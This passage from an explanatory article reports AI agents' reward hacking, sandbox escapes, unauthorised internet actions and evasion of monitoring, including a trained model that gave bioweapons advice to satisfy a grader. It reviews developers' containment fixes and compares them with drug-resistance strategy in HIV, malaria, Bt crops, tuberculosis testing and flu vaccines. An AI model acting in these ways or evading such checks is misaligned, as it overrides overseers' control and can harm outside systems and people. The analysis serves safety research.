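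In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Testers who need to study a model online can't rely on cutting the connection, so they have to depend on stated limits, monitoring, and the model staying within the exercise.

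### Training on known loopholes

OpenAI traces part of the July behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

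Anthropic tested this explanation by deliberately training a model, roughly the size of its Opus series, on 80 real environments with known loopholes. Earlier models had exploited some of these environments during actual training runs, and reviewers had found that the others were hackable. The researchers then gave the model simulated security tasks, some based on the summer's incidents. Another language model supplied the result of every action in these tasks.

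The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but their models received hints about the exploits. The new result is closer to ordinary training because the environments were real. It also gives developers a reason to prevent reward hacking even where the inflated scores do no harm. Still, the comparisons don't separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of additional training. The exposure was also extreme, since all 80 environments were hackable. When Anthropic reviewed its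 production environments in the spring, it flagged just over 10%, some for faults other than loopholes.

Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training was the only cause of its own incidents. The later assessment found no single root cause for biased reasoning, and the behaviour didn't become more common during the training runs examined.

### What the developers changed

The changes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe range from repairs of single flaws to defences that should apply to almost any exploit:

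| Change | Developer | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaws that agents used | OpenAI | Particular exploits |
| Fix or remove training environments that reward cheating | Anthropic | Known flaws, found by a search for several classes |
| Confirm that each task has a solution | Anthropic | A common reason for cheating |
| Check before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed | Anthropic | One class of failure, misconfiguration |
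| Block attempts to probe or leave the sandbox | Anthropic | Any exploit that involves a recognisable escape attempt |
| Surround risky work with two separate layers of network isolation | OpenAI | Any exploit that needs an outside connection |
| Monitor reasoning and actions in training and evaluation | OpenAI | Any exploit that the monitor recognises |

OpenAI designed the second layer of isolation on the assumption that agents will find unknown flaws in the first, which makes it the clearest use of a class-level prediction. Its value depends on how separate the layers are. If each layer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million when the failures are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 1,000 when both layers depend on the same vulnerable service. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can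 reach.

OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. They are now supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under such a rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop the run. If false alarms are common, the rule may cause many needless pauses, and staff may come to dismiss alerts too readily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

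Anthropic made several of its changes before the July disclosures. In February, it undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to an imagined reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. Anthropic believes this work prevented worse incidents but concedes that flawed environments still get past review.

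The two companies describe different uses of monitors in training. OpenAI plans to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour across its reinforcement learning. The model being trained may then learn to avoid detection, as in some of the experiments by Wong and colleagues. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding evasion, but gives few details. OpenAI also says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it is strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

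Anthropic also asks its outside evaluators to have the model try to escape from the sandbox before the real test begins, under close supervision and without internet access. Like the hacker-fixer loop, this can miss exploits. The evaluators must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, which would rule out some of the tasks that kept agents searching for shortcuts in July. Solvability may be hard to confirm for the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved, and dropping them all could remove the tasks that best measure a stronger model's abilities.

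## How do doctors and regulators act before they know how resistance will arise?

OpenAI added a second layer of isolation because it expected agents to find flaws in the first that nobody could yet name. Doctors and farm regulators have acted on similar predictions about evolving microbes and insects for decades. A drug or toxin kills the susceptible ones. If a few carry a genetic change that lets them survive, they multiply, and eventually most of the population descends from them. Resistance is easy to forecast when the population is large and the drug or toxin stays in use. The resistance mechanism, meaning the genetic or biochemical change that protects the survivors, is often much harder to forecast because many different changes can have the same effect.

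Three well-known policies rest on such forecasts. Doctors began to treat HIV with three drugs at once, the World Health Organization (WHO) told countries to combine malaria drugs, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required growers of insect-killing crops to plant some ordinary crops too. All three are more than 20 years old, so they have had time to fail.

### Three drugs against HIV

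Doctors at first gave HIV drugs one at a time. Feder, Harper and colleagues write in *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* that resistance evolved in nearly all patients within six months, and in some within weeks.

John Coffin's *HIV population dynamics in vivo* (1995) explained why drug resistance should be expected in HIV. The virus infects and kills enormous numbers of cells even while patients may have no symptoms for years. Coffin called the build-up of resistance mutations "inevitable and, in principle, predictable", and warned that some would be present before treatment began.

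In *HIV-1 Dynamics In Vivo*, Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996) gave five patients a strong drug and fitted a mathematical model to the fall in their virus levels. They estimated that a patient produces about 10 billion virus particles a day and that a new generation takes 2.6 days, or about 140 generations a year. David Ho, one of the researchers, argued in 1997 that every possible mutation must therefore occur many times a day, so any existing drug was bound to fail if used alone.

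Most virus particles never infect a cell. Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, give an estimate of about 100 million newly infected cells a day, and a mutation rate of about 3 in 100,000 for each position in the virus's genes each time it infects a cell. If resistance to each drug takes one particular mutation, and the mutations occur independently, the probabilities multiply:

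| Drugs the virus must resist | Chance per newly infected cell | How often it happens in one untreated patient |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 times a day |
| Two | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About once in 11 days |
| Three | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | About once in 1,000 years |

The last figure is sensitive to the mutation rate. Several different mutations can defeat the same drug, and Feder and colleagues put their total rate for a single drug at between 4 in 100,000 and 2 in 10,000. If the rates for all three drugs were at the top of that range, a virus resistant to all of them would arise about once every three or four years.

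The table also leaves out mutants that build up before treatment. A virus that already resists one drug needs fewer new mutations to resist three. *A combinatorial ledge* (1999) took this into account and concluded that, before treatment, a patient almost certainly has viruses resistant to two drugs but is very unlikely to have any resistant to three. *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection* is less reassuring. Under its deliberately cautious assumptions, about one virus in a billion already has three resistance mutations, so most patients would have some. Under milder assumptions, there are generally none. Three drugs is therefore a reasonable number, but the calculation doesn't show that it is always enough.

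#### Independent routes

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if escaping one drug makes a virus no more likely to escape the others. A single mutation that defeated all three drugs would invalidate the calculation even if it were very rare. If it arose in one in a billion newly infected cells, 30,000 times less often than an ordinary resistance mutation in the table, it would still appear about once every ten days rather than once in a thousand years.

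Some mutations do make a virus resistant to several drugs. *Multidrug-resistant human immunodeficiency virus type 1 strains resulting from combination antiretroviral therapy* (1996) examined mutations from patients who had taken zidovudine and didanosine together. One mutation, Q151M, gave partial resistance to both drugs and to two others, and a combination of four mutations gave greater resistance. All four drugs act on the same viral enzyme in much the same way.

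Feder and colleagues note that HIV mutations don't confer resistance across drug classes. Most modern treatments combine two drugs of the zidovudine type with one from another class, so a single mutation is much less likely to defeat the whole treatment.

Researchers had identified some HIV resistance mutations by the time three-drug treatment began in 1995, so doctors knew something about the mechanism. The calculation uses only the mutation rate and the number of mutations the virus needs, not which mutations they are. But someone choosing the three drugs has to know whether viruses that resist one also resist another.

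#### Drugs that act together

The argument for three drugs also assumes that the virus always faces all of them. According to Perelson and Ribeiro, each infected cell infects about eight others early in an untreated infection. Suppose that each drug cuts this number by 95% and that the effects multiply. With all three drugs, an infected cell then infects 8 × 0.05³ = 0.001 others. If the virus is resistant to one drug, the number is 8 × 0.05² = 0.02, which is still far below 1, so the resistant virus dies out.

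If the other two drugs fall to levels at which each only halves infection, each cell infected with resistant virus infects 8 × 0.5² = 2 more, and the resistant virus spreads. Each cell infected with ordinary virus, which the remaining drug still suppresses, infects only 0.1 more on average. The treatment then selects for resistance, and the virus can become resistant to the drugs one at a time instead of all at once.

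Clinical data suggest that this happens. Feder and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which 327 patients took lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir. Within two years, 79 of them (24%) had resistant virus, but only eight had virus that resisted all three drugs. In 35 patients the virus resisted only lamivudine, and in the other 36 it resisted two drugs, nearly always lamivudine and nelfinavir.

About half of the cases appeared in the second year, so mutants that existed before treatment can't explain them all. In a separate group of 2,692 patients in British Columbia, some first developed resistance after five years or more.

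Feder and colleagues simulated two explanations, each with 1,500 patients over ten years. In the first, patients missed doses, and lamivudine stayed in the body longer than the other drugs. In the second, patients took every dose, but the other two drugs barely reached the brain. Resistance to lamivudine came first in both. However, missed doses led to little resistance after the first year, unlike in real patients, and uneven drug spread through the body led almost only to lamivudine resistance. Neither explanation fits all the data, so the cause is still uncertain.

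Both explanations imply that a drug that lasts long or spreads well is more exposed to resistance, because it is left working alone. Doctors can therefore protect lamivudine by pairing it with drugs that last longer or spread better. In the same trial, another 326 patients took a boosted form of lopinavir, which lasts longer and spreads better, in place of nelfinavir. Of these, 19 (6%) developed resistance, a quarter of the rate with nelfinavir. This change didn't require anyone to predict a new mutation. The trial doesn't show whether lopinavir's longer life or its better spread reduced resistance.

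Such reasoning can also mislead. Efavirenz and related HIV drugs linger in the body, so a patient who stops all three drugs at once is in effect taking a single drug for a while. Doctors tried adding shorter-lived drugs to cover this period, but Feder and colleagues cite an observational study in which this did not change the risk of resistance.

Combination therapy may work for a different reason than the calculation suggests, in which case doctors adopted a very successful policy based on a partly mistaken theory. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* points out that treatment often fails when the virus has only one resistance mutation. If one mutation is enough for treatment to fail, the main benefit of using several drugs may be that they shrink the viral population, leaving fewer viruses that can mutate.

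### Artemisinin combinations for malaria

In 2001 the WHO recommended artemisinin-based combinations for malaria, before anyone knew how the parasite would resist artemisinin. Chloroquine and other older drugs were already failing. Artemisinin kills parasites very quickly, but the body removes it within hours, so each combination includes a partner drug that lasts for days or weeks. In 2006 the WHO called for an end to using artemisinin on its own.

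Researchers first reported resistant infections in western Cambodia about two years later, and finding a genetic marker took longer. Ariey and colleagues (2014) exposed parasites to artemisinin in a laboratory for five years, compared their genomes with those of related, unexposed parasites, and found a mutation in the kelch13 gene. Other mutations in the same gene were common in Cambodian infections that cleared slowly.

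The WHO could act earlier because the case for combinations depends on numbers of parasites and not on genes. A heavily infected patient may carry a trillion (10¹²) parasites. Artemisinin can kill all but one in 10,000 of them in each two-day cycle of the parasite's growth, and a three-day course covers two cycles, so about

10¹² ÷ (10⁴ × 10⁴) = 10,000

survive. The partner drug has to kill only these, and 10,000 parasites are much less likely than a trillion to include one that resists it. As with HIV, this assumes that patients take both drugs, that both work, and that no single mutation defeats both.

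The protection is also uneven, because the partner drug remains in the blood for days or weeks after artemisinin has gone. A parasite that arrives with a new mosquito bite during that time is exposed only to the partner drug, at a falling concentration, which favors the evolution of resistance.

In Southeast Asia, both drugs in the treatment became less effective. The kelch13 mutations slow artemisinin's killing of parasites but don't stop it, which is why doctors call the resistance partial. If artemisinin killed all but one in 100 parasites per cycle instead of all but one in 10,000, the partner drug would have to kill 100 million parasites. The parasites also became resistant to piperaquine, one of the partner drugs. By the late 2010s, the combination containing piperaquine was failing in about half the patients in a trial across Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam. Cambodia had by then switched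 back to mefloquine, an older partner drug.

Researchers have since confirmed partial resistance in Eritrea, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The main mutations there are also in kelch13, but they differ from the one that came to dominate in Southeast Asia, and several seem to have arisen locally. A defence aimed only at the Southeast Asian mutation would have missed them. The WHO's *World malaria report 2025* lists at least eight African countries with confirmed or suspected partial resistance.

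The combinations still cure most patients in Africa, mainly because the partner drugs still work. Most countries there rely on the same partner drug, lumefantrine, so they would all be vulnerable if it failed.

### Refuges for Bt crops

Farmers have grown Bt crops since 1996. These crops contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make the plants produce proteins toxic to certain insects. Because the plants produce these toxins all season, the insects are under constant pressure to evolve resistance. *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins* explains that the EPA treats the toxins as a public good and requires a resistance management plan before it registers a crop. The usual plan combines a high dose of toxin with a refuge, an area of ordinary plants where susceptible insects can survive.

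#### The genetics of a refuge

An insect has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Let q be the share of a gene's copies in the population that confer resistance. If the insects mate at random, a fraction q² of them have two resistant copies and a fraction 2q(1 − q) have one. For q = 0.001, one insect in a million has two resistant copies and about 2 in 1,000 have one.

If resistance is recessive, an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive on the crop, so only one in a million survives. If one copy is enough, about 2 in 1,000 survive, roughly 2,000 times as many.

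A refuge works well when resistance is recessive. The rare survivor from the Bt field almost certainly mates with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge. Their young have only one copy of the resistance gene and die if they feed on the Bt crop. A high dose can kill insects with one copy that would have survived a lower dose, so plant breeders can help make resistance recessive in practice.

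The difference over time is large. Let r be the share of insects that grow up in the refuge, and suppose that these all survive. In the recessive case, the share of resistant copies in the next generation is

q′ = [rq + (1 − r)q²] ÷ [r + (1 − r)q²],

while if one copy is enough it is

q′ = q ÷ [r + (1 − r)(2q − q²)].

Starting from q = 0.001, the number of generations until resistant copies make up more than half is:

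| Share of insects in the refuge | Resistance is recessive | One copy is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | About 60 | 3 |
| 20% | About 260 | 6 |
| 50% | About 1,000 | 12 |

With no refuge, the few survivors are the only parents of the next generation, so resistance takes over at once. A small refuge delays this for a long time if resistance is recessive, but for only a couple of generations if it isn't, which is less than a year for many pests.

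The model assumes random mating and ignores any disadvantage resistant insects have on ordinary plants, which would slow the spread of resistance. In *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, Carrière and Tabashnik (2023) found that pests have tended to overcome Bt crops where that disadvantage is small and where resistant insects do nearly as well on Bt plants as on ordinary ones.

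A regulator needs to know how rare resistance is at the start, whether one copy of the resistance gene protects an insect at the dose in the plant, and whether insects from the refuge will mate with the survivors. The regulator doesn't need to know which gene it is.

#### Results after 25 years

*Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) reviewed monitoring data on 24 pest species from the first 25 years of Bt crops. It divided the data into 73 cases, each the response of one species in one country to one toxin. In 26 cases, resistance had made the crop less effective in the field. Another 17 showed early signs of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. According to *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*, a December 2025 review, known cases of resistance in the field grew from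 three in 2005 to these 26 by 2020.

These totals alone are weak evidence about refuges, because countries and farmers differ in whether they plant them. The pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae damage cotton, allows a better comparison. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the United States eradicated the pest, China has controlled it with Bt cotton for more than 20 years, and in India it has become resistant.

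Refuges probably account for part of the difference. *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019) reports that refuges have been scarce in India. In China, many farmers sow second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton. About a quarter of the resulting plants lack the toxin by the ordinary rules of inheritance, so these farmers plant a refuge without setting land aside. The American result is harder to interpret because the eradication programme also released sterile moths and used other methods.

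India's farmers were growing cotton with two toxins, which should have been much harder for insects to overcome than one. If resistance to each toxin is recessive and inherited independently, with an allele frequency of 0.001, only one insect in a trillion survives both. But that figure applies only if both toxins still work when farmers plant the crop. If many insects already resist one toxin, the other has to work almost alone, like lamivudine given without other drugs.

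Something similar may be happening with the corn earworm in the United States. Inf'OGM's *25 years later insecticidal GMOs face insect resistance*, a French news site's critical account of the review, reports that only one toxin, Vip3Aa, still works against it there. The review already lists resistance to Vip3Aa among its early warnings.

The assumption that resistance is effectively recessive fails for the western corn rootworm, a beetle, because the Bt maize sold against it has never delivered a dose high enough to kill nearly all insects with one copy of a resistance gene. So a refuge of a given size was predictably going to delay resistance for less time than it would in a pest that the plants could kill more reliably. Some American populations of the beetle now resist every Bt toxin available against it.

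### What the planners still had to know

All three policies protected against mutations that nobody had identified, but each relies on an assumption about how resistance works. HIV treatment depends on it being hard for the virus to become resistant to several drugs at once, and Bt refuges depend mainly on resistance being recessive. Predicting that resistance will arise gives a planner a reason to act, but it doesn't show that either assumption is true.

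Feder and colleagues suggest four questions for anyone whose combination of drugs, antibiotics or herbicides has failed. Were all the drugs effective? Did resistance to one bring resistance to another? Did drug levels differ from place to place? Did they differ over time? Answering these questions doesn't require identifying a mutation, and planners can investigate all of them before a policy starts. For example, they can measure how long a drug lasts and how well it reaches different tissues, and pair drugs accordingly.

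Other assumptions are harder to check without a resistant specimen. To find out whether resistance is recessive, entomologists can breed resistant insects in a laboratory, cross them with susceptible ones, and see whether the young survive on Bt leaves. They don't need to know which gene is responsible. But *Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxins*, a review of reports from 20 countries, found inheritance that ranged from recessive to dominant (one copy is enough), so a regulator who has tested one resistant strain still has to guess whether resistance will be recessive in later ones.

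A planner who doubts an assumption can build in a larger margin. In the model above, a 50% refuge delays resistance four times as long as a 5% refuge when one copy of the resistance gene is enough for a moth to survive. The 25-year review also concludes that sufficiently abundant refuges can make up for some unfavourable conditions. But a farmer who gives half the land to ordinary plants loses much of the benefit of the Bt crop. Because moths fly between fields, each farmer also bears the full cost of a refuge but shares its protection with the neighbours, so too few farmers may follow a refuge rule for it to work.

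## When does medicine need the exact mutation, and does the comparison hold for AI?

Doctors can choose a drug combination, and regulators can set the size of a refuge, without knowing which mutation will eventually cause resistance. But to treat a particular patient, a doctor has to know whether the infection already resists the drug. Laboratories can test for this in two ways, only one of which can work for a mutation that nobody has described.

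### Growth tests and genetic tests

A growth test exposes the microbe to a fixed concentration of the drug and shows whether it still multiplies, so it detects resistance whatever the cause. A genetic test checks the microbe's DNA for changes already known to cause resistance. It is faster because it doesn't require waiting for the microbe to grow, but it finds only the changes it was designed to find.

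Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) is a bacterium that survives most drugs of the penicillin family. Its resistance usually comes from a gene called mecA, which makes a protein that these drugs bind poorly, so laboratories confirm MRSA by testing for the gene or the protein. *The emergence of mecC methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* describes a bacterium from a 2007 milk sample in southwest England that resisted two such drugs in growth tests but repeatedly tested negative for both mecA and its protein. Researchers then sequenced its whole genome and found a related gene, now called mecC, whose DNA is only about 69% identical to mecA.

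The researchers made the discovery because the two kinds of test disagreed. A laboratory that used only the genetic test would have recorded the bacterium as treatable. *Meticillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus with a novel mecA homologue* describes how the researchers then searched stored collections for other bacteria that seemed resistant but had no mecA. They found 65 more cases of mecC in the UK and Denmark, from people as well as cattle, and the oldest was a Danish blood sample from 1975.

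Growth tests can miss mecC too. *Rare Occurrence of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus CC130 with a Novel mecA Homologue* (Cuny, Layer and colleagues, 2011) reports that 11 of 12,691 German samples contained bacteria with mecC, and that these bacteria grew poorly on the plates laboratories use to screen for MRSA. At that frequency, about one in 1,150, a test that misses mecC is still right almost every time.

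#### Tuberculosis in Eswatini

Tuberculosis bacteria grow slowly, so a fast test is especially valuable. Xpert MTB/RIF is a cartridge-based genetic test that needs little laboratory equipment. It shows in about two hours whether an infection resists rifampicin, one of the main tuberculosis drugs. *Thin-Layer-Agar-Based Direct Phenotypic Drug Susceptibility Testing on Sputum in Eswatini* compared it with a growth test, which took a median of 18.4 days. A patient who waits that long may spend weeks on the wrong drugs and infect other people.

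Xpert examines only 81 base pairs, or letters of DNA, in a gene called rpoB. According to *Monitoring of First-line Drug Resistance Mutations Outside the Scope of Xpert MTB/RIF*, the common mutations in that stretch account for 95% to 97% of rifampicin resistance. The mutation I491F lies outside it. *MDR M. tuberculosis outbreak clone in Eswatini missed by Xpert* (Beckert, Sanchez-Padilla and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that I491F causes 0.5% of rifampicin resistance worldwide, so in most countries Xpert misses few cases because of it. But in Eswatini's national surveys, I491F accounted for 30% of rifampicin-resistant cases in 2009 and 58% in 2018, so by 2018 Xpert would have classed more than half of the country's resistant infections as treatable with rifampicin.

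The test may have helped the strain to spread. When Xpert detects resistance, the patient gets other drugs. Xpert misses I491F, so a patient with that mutation stays on rifampicin and may remain infectious for longer. *Evolution of Mycobacterium tuberculosis drug resistance in the genomic era* calls Eswatini the clearest example of a genetic test creating its own selective pressure. Judging by the two surveys, the ratio of I491F cases to other resistant cases grew by about 14% a year. However, Beckert and colleagues estimate that the strain arose around 1993, and it was already common before Eswatini adopted Xpert, so the test can't explain its early spread. In Botswana, *Tuberculosis Variant with Rifampin Resistance Undetectable by Xpert MTB/RIF, Botswana* traced a patient's infection to a chain of transmission that had lasted more than five years.

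A growth test should have caught the strain, and Eswatini gave one to every tuberculosis patient partly for that reason. But I491F causes only weak resistance, and the standard growth test usually missed it at the drug concentration that the WHO recommends. Vambe, Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted next-generation sequencing implementation in Eswatini identifies rifampicin and bedaquiline resistance*, compared four tests on the same 99 samples:

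| Test | Kind | Samples classed as rifampicin-resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted sequencing | Genetic, covers 18 genes | 70 |
| Xpert Ultra, a newer version of Xpert | Genetic | 27 |
| Standard growth test | Growth | 25 |
| Line probe assay | Genetic | 24 |

Most of these patients had already shown some sign of resistance, so the figures don't give the share among all tuberculosis patients. They do show that a growth test can miss some resistance. The test doesn't require anyone to know the mutation, but someone has to decide how much drug to use and how to grow the bacteria, and a weakly resistant microbe can then pass as a susceptible one. The slower growth test in the earlier comparison caught all eight infections with I491F. It detected 93.0% of all rifampicin resistance, against 62.5% for Xpert.

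The best result in the table came from a genetic test that covers many more genes. Knowing the exact mutations, doctors could choose drugs for each patient, and 31 of the 59 patients with full clinical records changed treatment. But this test depends on a list of genes too, and the list omits atpE, in which mutations can cause resistance to the newer drug bedaquiline. Doctors also need a catalogue to tell which of the mutations the test finds are harmful.

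### Influenza vaccines

Influenza vaccines depend even more on a named target, because manufacturers must make them from particular strains. The WHO recommends strains in February for the next northern winter, since production takes about six months. For 2025–26, it recommended individual viruses, such as A/Croatia/10136RV/2023 for the H3N2 component of egg-based vaccines.

The general forecast is easy to make. *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 subclade D.3.1* cites findings that H3N2 changes enough to form a new group every 3.3 years on average, and that just seven positions in the virus's proteins account for the major changes. If new groups appeared at random at that rate, the chance of one appearing in the nine months from February to November would be

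1 − e^(−0.75/3.3) ≈ 20%.

A manufacturer who knows this still can't make a vaccine without choosing a strain.

The WHO's flu vaccine recommendation for 2014–15 was out of date almost at once. According to the article *Influenza*, laboratories first detected the changed H3N2 viruses in late March 2014, after the WHO had issued it. Appiah, Blanton and colleagues (2015) report in *Influenza Activity* that most H3N2 viruses in the United States that season differed from the vaccine strain, which made the vaccine less effective.

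Vaccine effectiveness is the percentage by which vaccination lowers the risk of illness. *Mid-Season Estimates of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness against Influenza A(H3N2) Hospitalization* reports an estimate of −8% in Canada against H3N2 illness treated outside hospital (95% confidence interval −50% to 23%), so the vaccine helped little, if at all. Yet *Trivalent inactivated influenza vaccine effective against influenza A(H3N2) variant viruses in children* found 37% effectiveness against influenza A in Japanese children during the same winter, also with a mismatched vaccine strain. Japan used a different vaccine strain and the study covered only children, so the results aren't directly comparable.

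In 2025, the virus changed again after the WHO had chosen its vaccine strains. A new branch of H3N2, subclade K, dominated the start of the season, and antibodies from ferrets exposed to the vaccine strains reacted weakly to it. The vaccine still worked about as well as usual. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* estimates that, soon after vaccination, the vaccine cut emergency visits and hospital admissions by 72–75% in people under 18 and by 32–39% in adults. Across Europe, the nine studies in *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* estimated effectiveness at 25–45% for all ages.

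Estimates from China varied. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* found 23.5% effectiveness among outpatients. *Northern Hemisphere 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness during months with influenza A(H3N2)* found that vaccination in Suzhou roughly halved outpatient visits for influenza but had no statistically significant effect on hospital admissions.

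A defence built for one target can therefore protect against its relatives, but it is hard to predict how well. Judging by the ferret antibodies, the season should have been worse than it was. Health authorities deal with this by combining the two kinds of prediction. They expect the virus to change, so they monitor it all year and revise the vaccine on a fixed schedule, each time choosing the most suitable strain known at the time.

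### Forecasting resistance to a new drug

Drug developers can study resistance before a drug reaches patients. In the United States, a company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an antimicrobial drug must describe any known resistance mechanisms and any studies of how common they are. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for laboratory work on how readily resistance develops. The company doesn't have to predict which mutation will matter in patients.

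Researchers often measure the share of bacteria that survive several times the dose that normally stops them growing. *Leaks in the Pipeline* (Prasad, Seiple and colleagues, 2022) discusses GSK2251052, an antibiotic that blocks an enzyme bacteria need to make proteins. In early screening, about one bacterium in 10 million became resistant in a single step. At that rate, an infection of a billion bacteria would contain about 100 resistant ones. If those doubled every hour while the drug killed the rest, the infection would be back to a billion bacteria in about 23 hours.

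GlaxoSmithKline tested the drug on patients with complicated urinary infections. Three of the 14 patients who received it had resistant bacteria after one day of treatment. According to the summary in the EU Clinical Trials Register, these bacteria could tolerate over 32 times as much of the drug as before. The company stopped the trial in 2012 because it feared that patients would deteriorate rapidly. It also stopped a trial in abdominal infections as a precaution. Sequencing then showed that the mutations affected one part of the target enzyme and did the bacteria little harm.

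The screening result was a fair warning of resistance, although it didn't identify the mutations. But a resistance rate alone doesn't show whether a drug is worth developing. Prasad and colleagues report similar rates for two other experimental antibiotics, both of which failed because of safety problems before resistance could become an issue. Of the 13 discontinued drugs they reviewed, only GSK2251052 failed because of resistance.

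A high rate may also mean only that doctors shouldn't use the drug alone. In *Combination therapy delays antimicrobial resistance after adaptive laboratory evolution of Staphylococcus aureus*, stopping the bacteria took over 128,000 times as much rifampicin after seven days of exposure. Rifampicin remains a main tuberculosis drug because doctors combine it with others. *Evaluation of the characteristics of leucyl-tRNA synthetase (LeuRS) inhibitor AN3365* (Monteferrante, Jirgensons and colleagues, 2016) tested a combination with GSK2251052, whose earlier name was AN3365. Adding colistin, an older antibiotic, reduced the build-up of resistant bacteria, but colistin belongs to a family of drugs that can damage the kidneys.

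The rifampicin result came from laboratory evolution, which forecasts resistance over a longer period. Each day, researchers grow bacteria at several drug concentrations and start the next day's cultures from the bacteria that survived the highest concentration. Daruka and colleagues (2025), in *ESKAPE pathogens rapidly develop resistance against antibiotics in development in vitro*, studied 13 antibiotics that were in development or had come into use since 2017. Within 60 days, four important species of bacteria developed resistance strong enough to matter in patients. The new drugs were about as vulnerable to resistance as those already in use.

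Laboratory evolution can also identify the mutations, which a count of survivors cannot do. Daruka and colleagues found that such mutations already existed in natural populations, and that resistance genes that bacteria can pass to one another were common in samples from patients, soil and the human gut. Some combinations of drug and bacterium were less prone to resistance, so developers can use the forecast to choose among drugs as well as to anticipate failure.

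Resistance to bedaquiline existed before doctors could prescribe the drug. Beckert and colleagues estimate that one mutation that weakens the drug's effect arose in Eswatini's I491F strain about seven years before the 2009 survey. In the later study by Vambe and colleagues, 87 of 159 rifampicin-resistant infections had mutations in the same gene. Of the 48 affected patients with a known treatment history, only one had taken bedaquiline before, so the others had probably caught a strain that was already resistant.

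### Where reward hacking resembles resistance

Any lesson from microbes for AI is an inference, because the evidence comes from separate fields. The closest parallel is probably between drug combinations and independent checks on an agent. A second drug or check adds little if whatever defeats the first also defeats the second. A developer can measure this overlap by collecting cheats that evade the first monitor and running the second monitor on them, much as a laboratory tests whether microbes that resist one drug also resist another.

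In such a test, the probe that Jiang and colleagues built caught nearly all the cheats that had slipped past their word-frequency detector. But the probe wasn't part of the model's reward in that run, so the model had no reason to evade it. A better test would use both detectors to penalise cheating from the start. HIV can become resistant to drugs one at a time, which also suggests using both from the start rather than adding the second after the model has learned to evade the first.

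Outcome checks resemble growth tests because they can reveal a cheat without identifying the method. In Countdown-Code, checking the arithmetic exposed false solutions however the model had produced them, and TRACE tests for early access to the reward, whatever the exploit. But outcome checks can also miss cheats. A weak test suite may accept a wrong program, much as the standard growth test missed weakly resistant tuberculosis, and checking only the answer will not catch an agent that copied a correct one.

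A deeper problem with this comparison is that the verifier measures only a proxy for what the developer wants, while a growth test measures almost exactly what the doctor wants to know, which is whether the microbe survives the drug. An outcome check is useful only if it is harder to fool than the score it checks, and for most software tasks nobody has an exact outcome check.

Detectors built for known exploits resemble Xpert. They are cheap and fast, and they may be right nearly all the time until training favours the cheats they miss. The rise of I491F suggests that a developer shouldn't judge such a detector by its past accuracy alone. Eswatini learned how common the strain was from occasional national surveys. A developer could similarly take a random sample of the attempts that passed every routine check and examine them much more thoroughly. If 1% of those attempts used some unknown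 exploit, a sample of about 300 would include at least one with 95% probability, since

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The reviewers would still have to recognise the exploit, and they would need a far larger sample to find one that occurred once in 100,000 attempts.

Training can still find an exploit that rare, just as an infection of a billion bacteria can contain mutants that occur once in 10 million. Xiaomi used about 25,000 attempts per training step, so an exploit that a model tried once in 100,000 attempts would appear about once every four steps. This is one reason to attack an environment before training, as Xiaomi's hack agent did. Laboratory evolution does much the same for drugs by applying strong selection pressure where resistance does little harm.

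### Where the comparison breaks down

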